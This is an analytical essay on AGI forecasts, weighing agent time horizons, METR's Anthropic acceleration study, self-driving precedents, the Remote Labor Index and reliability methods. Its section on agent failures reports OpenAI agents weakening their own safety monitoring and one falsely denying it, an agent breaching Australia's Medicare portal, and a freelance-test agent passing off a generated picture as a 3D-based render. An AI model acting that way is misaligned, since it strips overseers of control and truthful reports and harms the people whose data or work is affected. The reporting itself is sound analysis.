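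Removing the unclear requests is also debatable. It makes sense for measuring what a model can do in ideal conditions. But working out what a colleague wants, or asking when it isn't obvious, is part of most jobs, so a test of whether a model is "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's charter requires, should include unclear requests.

### Whether the gap is growing

Naam points out that a constant gap between the real-world and benchmark horizons would only delay the forecasts. But he also claims that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly, which would be a more serious problem for them. He says that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon fell further behind both the *AI 2027* scenario and extrapolations of METR's chart.

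OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, based on its own benchmark results, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, TechRadar reports. If the 80% horizon doubles with every five points, it should double about every 3.7 months for OpenAI's models, almost exactly METR's pace. That match may be partly accidental, because the five-point rule of thumb comes from Epoch's index, which uses a different mix of benchmarks. In the table above, however, the 80% horizon took 19 months to double.

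The 19-month doubling time is very fragile, however, because it depends on extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and the doubling time under eight months. At 37%, the horizon would have shrunk since March. Naam may have better evidence from OpenAI's results on shorter tasks, but a classifier error of a few percentage points could still change his conclusion about growth.

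The same changes have much less effect on the growth of the 50% horizon, whose doubling time stays between 4.8 and 5.3 months. The doubling time on METR's benchmark is 3.6 months, so by this measure the gap did widen, by a factor of about 1.5 in seven months. Naam is probably right that the gap is widening, but the evidence that it is widening dramatically is weak.

Defenders of the agents often argue that researchers hand over harder work as models improve. OpenAI's figures control for task length but not difficulty. If the three-hour jobs of October were harder than those of March, the agents improved by more than the success rates suggest. The September post partly supports this, since it reports that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. But monitoring and technical help also grew, which would make the success rates overstate the improvement. It is not known which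 effect was larger, but OpenAI could find out by giving each new model the same set of tasks from March.

### How unreliable agents can still speed up research

Naam's critics can also reply that his measure leaves out what agents contribute under supervision. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It judged that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi infers from this that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation.

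This finding is compatible with a 16-minute horizon, because an agent that fails on half its tasks can still save a great deal of labor if someone notices the failures quickly and retrying takes little effort. OpenAI's researchers value their agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

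Such answers show that the agents are useful, but not how much they speed up research. In September, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of "research output" for every day its researchers worked. But OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, which was 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the company had not shown a matching increase in scientific output. The same objection applies to October's higher average of 5.7 agent days per researcher.

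The quality of the agents' ideas is a better guide to how close they are to working alone. OpenAI asked its researchers who had the main ideas behind its recent models. The researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Others complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced "AI slop" that needed close review.

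METR's published findings on Anthropic also leave out key evidence at Anthropic's insistence, which Naam and thezvi both criticize. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs, although their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the acceleration would continue if Anthropic's spending stopped growing.

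### What the records imply for the dates

These figures are strong evidence against Brockman's claim that OpenAI had reached AGI by September 2026, if AGI means what the charter says. In October, agents working without help at the company that knows them best failed more than half the time on tasks lasting a few hours. Research at a leading AI company is harder than most paid work, so AI might be able to do the charter's "most economically valuable work" sooner. But the models Epoch tested also fell short on graphic design and short articles, which are more ordinary jobs.

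OpenAI's automated researcher is due in March 2028, which leaves 17 months for the trend to continue. If the 50% horizon in OpenAI's records keeps doubling every five months, it will reach about 23 hours, or three working days, by then. If the doubling time shortens to METR's 3.6 months, the horizon will reach about 59 hours. An extrapolation from the benchmark gives roughly 590 hours. At either doubling rate, the agents could handle substantial pieces of a project on their own, perhaps including pieces that would take someone new to the code much longer, but a system that delivers large projects autonomously would need faster progress.

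The end of Hassabis's range looks more plausible. At a five-month doubling time, the 50% horizon would be around ten working weeks by the end of 2029. The records are a much weaker basis for predicting when agents will reliably complete tasks of that length, because the growth of the 80% horizon is so uncertain. They also leave out most of the planning and judgment that researchers keep for themselves, and Hassabis's definition of AGI includes those abilities.

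OpenAI and Google chose what to measure, and both have a stake in what people believe about AGI. OpenAI gains little from reporting that its agents fail at three-quarters of inference coding, or that "humans are still central", so the low success rates are more credible than flattering ones would be. The upward trend calls for more caution, because it supports the company's target and could partly reflect a changing mix of tasks. Outsiders can't rerun the classifier or see the sessions.

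OpenAI also uses the figures to argue for regulation. It wants a law requiring AI companies to report signs of recursive self-improvement, and on the weekend of the September post its chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily. These positions give OpenAI a reason besides sales to stress how quickly its agents are improving, though that doesn't show that anyone adjusted the numbers.

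Epoch's test is a useful check because Epoch has no AGI date of its own to meet. If its two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 percentage points in about a month, while OpenAI's gained none. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but a few more on the same tasks would show whether the improvement in OpenAI's own records also appears when people outside the company do the grading.

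## What deployed products show, from self-driving cars to office agents

Self-driving cars are the usual precedent for a long delay between an impressive AI demonstration and a service people can depend on. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, Andrej Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in an early car from the Google project that became Waymo. Karpathy, who later co-founded OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the drive was perfect and that he had thought the product was very close.

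Executives expected self-driving cars sooner than they arrived. When California legalised testing in September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have the technology within five years. In April 2019, Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but Tesla had none by the end of 2020. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast.

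Waymo was operating its robotaxi service commercially in 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In late October, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo keeps its fleet sizes secret, but California's regulator publishes ride counts. Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

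The cars also appear to be safer than human drivers. Waymo researchers compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury. The study covers driving only through early 2025, before most of the expansion, and Waymo has a financial interest in the result.

### The march of nines

Karpathy calls what happened in between a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, a product that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% has three. He told Patel that each nine takes the same amount of work. His team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla.

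Each additional nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, although the returns diminish in percentage points, with the third nine adding less than one. A failure rate that drops tenfold for every fixed amount of work is falling exponentially, which is the kind of progress METR reports for time horizons. Karpathy and the companies could therefore agree that progress is exponential and disagree only about how fast it is.

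Adding two or three nines in five years means adding one every 20 to 30 months. That is close to the rate Ord estimated for AI agents in 2025, which was one nine every two years. At METR's current doubling time, Ord's method gives one nine a year.

That difference matters a lot for dates. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, reported that Karpathy put AGI at least a decade away. At Tesla's pace, a decade would add four to six nines of reliability. At one nine a year, agents would gain four by late 2029 and six by late 2031, and the earlier date is close to Hassabis's latest estimate. Karpathy had other reasons for his decade, including weaknesses in long-term planning and reasoning, so faster gains in reliability would not be enough to change his mind. No one has measured whether agents gain a nine a year.

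A rough calculation shows that his account fits the history of driving. Patel said a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles. Suppose a demonstration car fails on one five-mile trip in ten, or once every 50 miles. Matching the human driver would then take an 8,000-fold improvement, or nearly four more nines. At Tesla's pace, that would take six and a half to ten years. Starting from Karpathy's ride in 2014, the car would match the human driver between 2020 and 2024.

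The later nines may take more work than he allows, because rare failures are hard to find. An employer needs about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% sure that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 to be equally sure that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. A big fleet makes rare failures easier to find. At California's current volume, a fault that ruins one ride in 100,000 turns up about 15 times a month. AI companies have far more users than Waymo has passengers, but someone who receives a report with one wrong figure may never find out, whereas a passenger notices when the car stops in the middle of the road.

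### How far the comparison carries

Patel objected that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person waving traffic down the road. He argued that today's models already have a good deal of that, so moving them into a new line of work might be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was unsure how much of this the models already have, since they remain fallible and have many gaps. He agreed with Patel that running one more copy of a model is far cheaper than building one more car.

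Office errors are also easier to undo than a driver's misjudged turn at a junction. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of the code, and an editor can send back a bad draft. Retrying helps too, at least when failures are random and someone can recognise a good result.

Karpathy answered that software mistakes can be worse than car crashes. One security hole can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. Patel added that agents work so quickly that a mistake made once in every seven years' worth of human work would happen much sooner than that. A thousand copies working at human speed would make such a mistake every two and a half days.

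Driverless cars did arrive, but in October 2025 Karpathy disputed even that. He called the deployments "pretty minimal" and uneconomical, and suspected that remote staff were more involved than passengers realised, though he admitted that he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. "Pretty minimal" no longer describes the deployments well. His doubt about the economics is harder to dismiss, because Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, although taxis with drivers also cruise empty.

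Self-driving is also only one case, and sceptics cite it because it ran late. It is a better guide to work where, as in driving, a mistake can take effect before anyone catches it, do serious harm and be impossible to undo. Examples include sending payments, changing a live database and setting a patient's dose. It is mostly a weaker guide to first drafts, literature searches and code that has to pass review before release. Karpathy made the same distinction within programming, between software that holds other people's data and "vibe coding", where someone casually prompts a model for a program and little depends on the result.

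The tolerance for errors varies within jobs as well as between them. An agent that prepares the monthly payroll for a manager to approve can be useful despite errors that would be unacceptable if it released the money itself. A system could in principle meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers "most economically valuable work", without doing the parts of jobs that resemble driving. It could not meet Hassabis's definition that way, because his requires all human cognitive capabilities.

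### Failures of agents in use

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

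In October, OpenAI described two other cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done it. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a test on freelance work in which GPT-5.5 was asked for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture, but the picture came from an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to be based on was untextured and misshapen, which a client who looked only at the picture could have missed.

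These failures bear on the AGI dates in different ways. The bathroom failure began with a lack of skill, and rising capability should make such cases rarer, because a model that can build the room doesn't need to fake the picture. Getting into a government health portal takes skill. When an agent goes beyond what its users or the law allow, greater capability makes the damage larger unless its developers also improve its restraint. An employer can plan around an agent that can't do architecture much more easily than around one that might switch off the monitoring. The two monitoring cases could be either kind of failure, since nobody has established whether the agents misunderstood their instructions or overrode them.

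By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. Calculating a failure rate from that count would also require knowing how many times the agents were used. If the 19 cases came from a million sessions, the rate was one in about 53,000, but if they came from a hundred million, it was one in about five million. The true number of incidents is also unknown, because a company can publish only the incidents that someone notices, and one that looks harder will find more. The count can rise while agents become safer, if use grows faster than the failure rate falls.

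Waymo's record is much easier to judge than that of office agents because the company and its regulators count rides and miles as well as crashes. No comparable public count exists for the agents.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), the freelance test with the fake bathroom, measures the share of attempted projects that an AI agent completes acceptably. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects collected from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

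At the launch in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, and by 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The best result thus rose from 6 acceptable projects to 99 in about a year. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

The Center for AI Safety calculates that the top score doubles every three months and suggests that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. As Welingelichte Kringen points out, that is a forecast, and a percentage can't keep doubling. The odds of an acceptable result can, and they rose from 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, doubling every 2.6 months. At that rate, the best agent would reach 90% around the end of August 2027. But that date depends heavily on one model with nearly twice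 the score of the next. With Opus 5.5 as the end point, the same calculation gives about May 2028 for 90%, which would be only the first of Karpathy's nines.

Some of the improvement from 2.5% to 15.8% came from changes to the test setup. In the first round, each agent could spend at most $30 on a project. In July the limit was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other agents, and a second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. These changes make the test more like real use, but they also complicate the claim about cost. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average project's price of $633. The actual cost was lower because many projects finished under the limit, but neither figure includes the time a client would spend finding the acceptable results.

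Agents did no worse on RLI projects that had taken people longer, and perhaps slightly better, which conflicts with a basic assumption of time-horizon forecasts. If errors simply compounded with length, agents should have failed more often on the longer projects. Agents still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional does quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours. The evidence is limited because the three models in the July update had only 15, 20 and 38 successes, and the hours a person needs may be a poor guide to how many steps an agent takes. Still, the result suggests that the kind of task matters more than its length across office work in general.

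Reviewers attributed 45.6% of the first agents' failures to poor quality and 35.7% to incomplete work, with some projects counted in more than one category. Other failed projects contained corrupt files, or a house whose design changed from one view to the next. In November, consistency across many files and, more surprisingly, programming were still common problems.

The 41.3% result is limited evidence about AGI because the test leaves out physical work, dealing with clients and anything that takes months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expected scores on the RLI and similar tests to track real usefulness, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for even high scores to imply that whole professions could be automated. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*,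 says such tests lack tasks that depend on other tasks and other people, goals that change along the way, and disagreement afterwards about whether the work was any good.

Fable 5.2's other results support them. The model satisfied reviewers on 41% of freelance projects but met Epoch's employee standard on none of the tasks in Hong's November round. If that round had 11 tasks, like the first, and the model's true success rate on them were 41%, the chance of it failing them all would be about 1 in 340. Epoch may simply be stricter than a freelancer's client, but its tasks also require the model to find context that a freelance brief supplies.

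### Business use and profits

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of the companies it surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that this share had not grown. AI has had little visible effect on the wider economy so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* tracks 12 indicators of an AI-driven transformation, and seven of them showed no evidence of one as of May.

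Use has therefore spread well ahead of measurable results. Unreliability helps explain both, and a little arithmetic shows how.

Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, checking an agent's version takes 12 minutes, and the employee redoes whatever the agent got wrong. If the agent succeeds half the time, the employee spends an average of 42 minutes per task (12 checking and 30 redoing), which saves 30% of the time. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the average falls to 18 minutes.

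After that the gains almost stop. At 99% the employee still spends nearly 13 minutes, and even with a perfect agent, checking the work takes 12 minutes. As long as nobody dares to skip the checking, one person can do the work of at most five.

The cost of an undetected mistake determines when an employer can stop checking an agent's work. Suppose an employee's hour costs $50, so that a check costs $10. If an undetected mistake costs $100, the employer should stop checking once the agent succeeds about 80% of the time. The threshold rises to about 99% if the mistake costs $1,000, and to about 99.99% if it costs $100,000. Karpathy's march of nines therefore applies to office work too. A company can use agents widely on tasks where mistakes cost little and keep people on everything else, and its accounts may show little change.

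Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, notes that Karpathy expected the "year of agents" to take a decade because he meant agents that are "almost like an employee or an intern". By the looser definition, a model that uses tools, agents had already arrived. Companies can truthfully report that millions of people use these tool-using models, and can earn a lot of money from them, without having built the employee-like agents Karpathy meant.

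The pattern is similar in freelance hiring, where clients were still paying people, in part to work with AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, and some freelancers could easily be getting larger projects while others find fewer jobs.

### What slow adoption says about capability

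The best RLI score rose more than sixfold over roughly the same period that McKinsey's figure stayed flat at 37%, so the flat figure doesn't show that the models have stopped improving. Companies take time to sign contracts, connect software to their records, satisfy lawyers and insurers, and reorganise the work. Karpathy made this point about cars when he asked what the office equivalent would be of people stopping a Waymo by putting a traffic cone on it. A survey taken in one year mostly reflects tools that companies chose the year before. Profit is also a poor measure of usefulness, because companies that all cut costs with the same tool may pass the savings on to customers.

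Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them, so the models may be less useful than their scores suggest. That would explain weak profits just as well as slow-moving companies would, so the profits are weak evidence in either direction.

Patel offered an argument for giving slow adoption more weight. Nobody has to work out how to integrate an experienced, capable immigrant into the economy, because the immigrant finds a job or starts a company. A system that could match people at most work should remove many of the obstacles to its own adoption by reading the company's files, asking colleagues what they need and learning the software. If such systems were already on sale, the slow spread of AI through ordinary businesses would be hard to explain, so the adoption figures count against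 the claim that AGI arrived in 2026. They are much weaker evidence about whether it will arrive by 2028 or 2029, because the promised systems are supposed to remove the obstacles that a good assistant can't.

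## Whether scaling and new methods can close the gap

To remove the obstacles to its own adoption, an agent would have to make far fewer errors than today's agents, or catch its errors without a person's help. Developers are trying to achieve this by training larger models, comparing repeated attempts at the same task, checking results with other software, teaching models to decline what they can't do, and giving them better memory. AI also now helps develop new models, which could speed up all this work.

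### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models usually make fewer mistakes per step, and under p^n a small drop in the error rate greatly lengthens the tasks a model can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues measured this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that needs no outside knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

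Almost every model got the first addition right, but even the best, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had gone wrong in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate much longer than smaller ones that had done almost as well at the start, so a test of single steps would have missed most of the benefit of size.

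The models also made more errors per turn as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to produce likely continuations of text, which makes a model likely to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate when a long record was correct, but still did worse when it contained errors.

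Reasoning kept earlier errors from reducing later accuracy, which increasing model size had not done. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not do more than six, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, did over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 with 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

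If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made one error in about 9,750 additions and Gemini one in about 540. Their accuracies, 99.99% and 99.8%, would look almost identical on an ordinary test. At that error rate, GPT-5 would have a 60% chance of completing the 5,000 steps in Hassabis's warning about compounding errors without an error.

But those steps would all be additions, whereas in most real projects actions vary in difficulty and more than one plan can be correct. Sinha and colleagues say that progress on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

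### OpenAI's pretraining record

Most of a model's size and computing power goes into pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well the company's models do this on its internal code, measured by log-perplexity (also called loss), where lower is better. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of 40% on average (a geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

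Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further new abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Using the same data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

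The sevenfold figure partly reflects how little progress came before it. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over the same period, METR's 50% time horizon for OpenAI's models rose from under four minutes to more than six hours. Almost all of that gain must have come from later stages of training, reasoning and better software around the model. Pretraining loss is therefore a poor guide to how long a task an agent can finish, though improvement in pretraining on top of these other gains is good news for the companies.

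Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI used little test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Google DeepMind researchers raised an objection that matters more for reliability. They said that a low loss doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. For example, a model can predict how a payroll report would continue and still get an employee's pay wrong.

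### Repetition and voting

Voting among repeated attempts is much cheaper than training a better model. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three attempts will be wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), and a majority of five will be wrong 0.9% of the time.

Majority voting doesn't remove errors that the attempts share. Suppose the agent fails 10% of the time, and half of those failures come from tasks it never gets right. A majority vote over three attempts would reduce the error rate to 5.8%, and no number of attempts could bring it below 5%.

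GPT-5.5's results on tau-bench suggest that taking a majority vote over repeated attempts can bring little benefit. The model was right in 79.5% of single runs. Two patterns of results fit its scores. With three attempts per task, a majority vote would get 21 of the 26 tasks right (81%) under one pattern but only 19 (73%) under the other, in which five tasks succeeded just once. An airline would also have to run the attempts on copies of its database, because they could otherwise change real bookings before the vote.

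Voting works far better when developers can divide a job into tiny steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly. It gave each move to a fresh "microagent" that saw only what it needed for that move, and accepted an answer once it led by a set number of votes.

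Voting is affordable because a small increase in the required lead greatly reduces errors. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a required lead of k votes lets the wrong answer win with probability 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k). When votes are 99% accurate, a lead of three produces an error about once in 970,000 steps, which gives a 34% chance of completing the puzzle. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%, because each additional vote in the lead divides the error rate by about 99.

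MAKER is a counterexample to the idea that a long chain of steps by unreliable models must eventually fail. Using a fresh microagent for each step also prevents self-conditioning, since no record of past mistakes builds up. But the method of solving the Towers of Hanoi is known in advance, and every move has one correct answer. Neither is true of a research project, and dividing it into steps is a large part of the work. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting lengthened runs only marginally in the running-total test, where the model answered many steps at once.

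### Checking answers from outside

A reliable checker can find a correct answer even when nearly every attempt is wrong. If an agent solves a problem once in 1,000 independent attempts, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a solution, though voting would be useless for finding it.

Mathematics has such a checker. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, and a small, well-tested program can confirm that each step follows from the last. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If every agent ran throughout, the work took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for a single agent. Failed attempts used computing power but could not make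 the finished proof wrong.

The same month, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). They needed much less invention than the Navier–Stokes agents, but their proof was very long and a single invalid step would ruin it. They succeeded despite the tiny chance of success that the p^n formula implies, because the checker identifies each bad step, which let them repair errors before building on them.

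The Navier–Stokes result is also evidence for Altman's idea of AGI, which he ties closely to invention. The strength of that evidence depends partly on an unresolved dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The proof is correct either way, but if Buckmaster is right, the agents contributed less of the central idea.

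Most work has no perfect checker, and an imperfect one is much less useful when correct answers are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the agent is right half the time, 99% of the accepted answers will be correct, but if it is right once in 1,000 attempts, only 9% will be. Automated software tests are often much weaker than this hypothetical checker, since project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that passed them.

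Marcus has argued that much of the recent progress came from code interpreters, verification and other software around the model, which he calls a vindication of "neurosymbolic AI", the combination of neural networks with explicit rules. He may well be right about the cause. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what systems can do, not how they are built, and an employer using AI for payroll cares only whether the results are correct. If rule-based tools make agents reliable, that weakens the case for ever larger models more than it weakens the companies' timelines. It would support Marcus's own forecast only if such tools can't be extended to tasks without clear rules.

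### Training models to decline

An agent that knows which tasks it will fail could pass those to a person and do the rest alone. But language models often guess when they don't know the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) reports asking three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows mathematically that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little to distinguish the true date from other plausible ones. By the paper's analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

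Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks score that answer zero, the same as a wrong one, so guessing can't lower a model's score. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t. A correct answer would earn one point, declining would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 90% chance of being right.

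Such a rule removes the reward for guessing, but it works only as well as the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. The Princeton agents scored 0.57 to 0.80 for discrimination on GAIA. The table shows how many tasks an agent with 80% accuracy would have to decline to make the rest more reliable, assuming its confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers.

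| Accuracy wanted on tasks it accepts | Tasks declined, discrimination 0.75 | Tasks declined, discrimination 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 12% |
| 95% | 78% | 22% |
| 99% | Over 99% | 47% |

With discrimination of 0.75, declining tasks can't make an agent dependable, because it would have to refuse nearly everything. With discrimination of 0.95, the agent could do about half of the work alone at 99% accuracy, which would save a great deal of labor. Declining could therefore be one of the most valuable remedies for unreliability in ordinary office work, but it depends on discrimination, which had improved unevenly in the models released up to May 2026.

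### Memory and learning on the job

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. An agent can consult its notes and the record of its current task, but when the task ends, it keeps only what it wrote down. A new employee who gets the payroll wrong in January and hears why will probably get it right in February, while an agent may repeat the mistake every month.

Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 once it could keep its reasoning between moves, which suggests that some apparent failures of intelligence are failures of short-term memory and easy to fix. But keeping more of the record can also do harm. When Sinha and colleagues removed earlier turns from it, models without reasoning stopped repeating their own errors. An agent has to remember what it learned and discard its mistakes, which again requires telling them apart.

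Continual learning would go further by letting a model's parameters change with experience. This could repair the persistent failures that voting can't, because each correction would improve the model's later work. But new training can also damage old skills, so an employer who had watched an agent complete 300 tasks without failure could no longer rely on that record once the agent had changed.

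For continual learning there is no public result as strong as MAKER or the Fermat proof, although Hassabis's definition of AGI requires it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The companies don't need to know today which method will work if AI can help them find it. METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI has begun to help. METR staff examined internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

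The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Item response theory, a statistical method, estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models can be placed on one scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests. Analysts then fit one straight line to the scores before a given date and another to the scores after it, and compare the slopes.

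METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. METR acknowledges that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers mostly tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

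Employees gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated this as very weak evidence. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In METR's May survey (METR, 2026), its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they remembered that trial. Anthropic's engineers also write eight times as many lines of code as before, but Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

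#### AI or higher spending

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its researchers estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though they consider this figure very uncertain. By that estimate, if the pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

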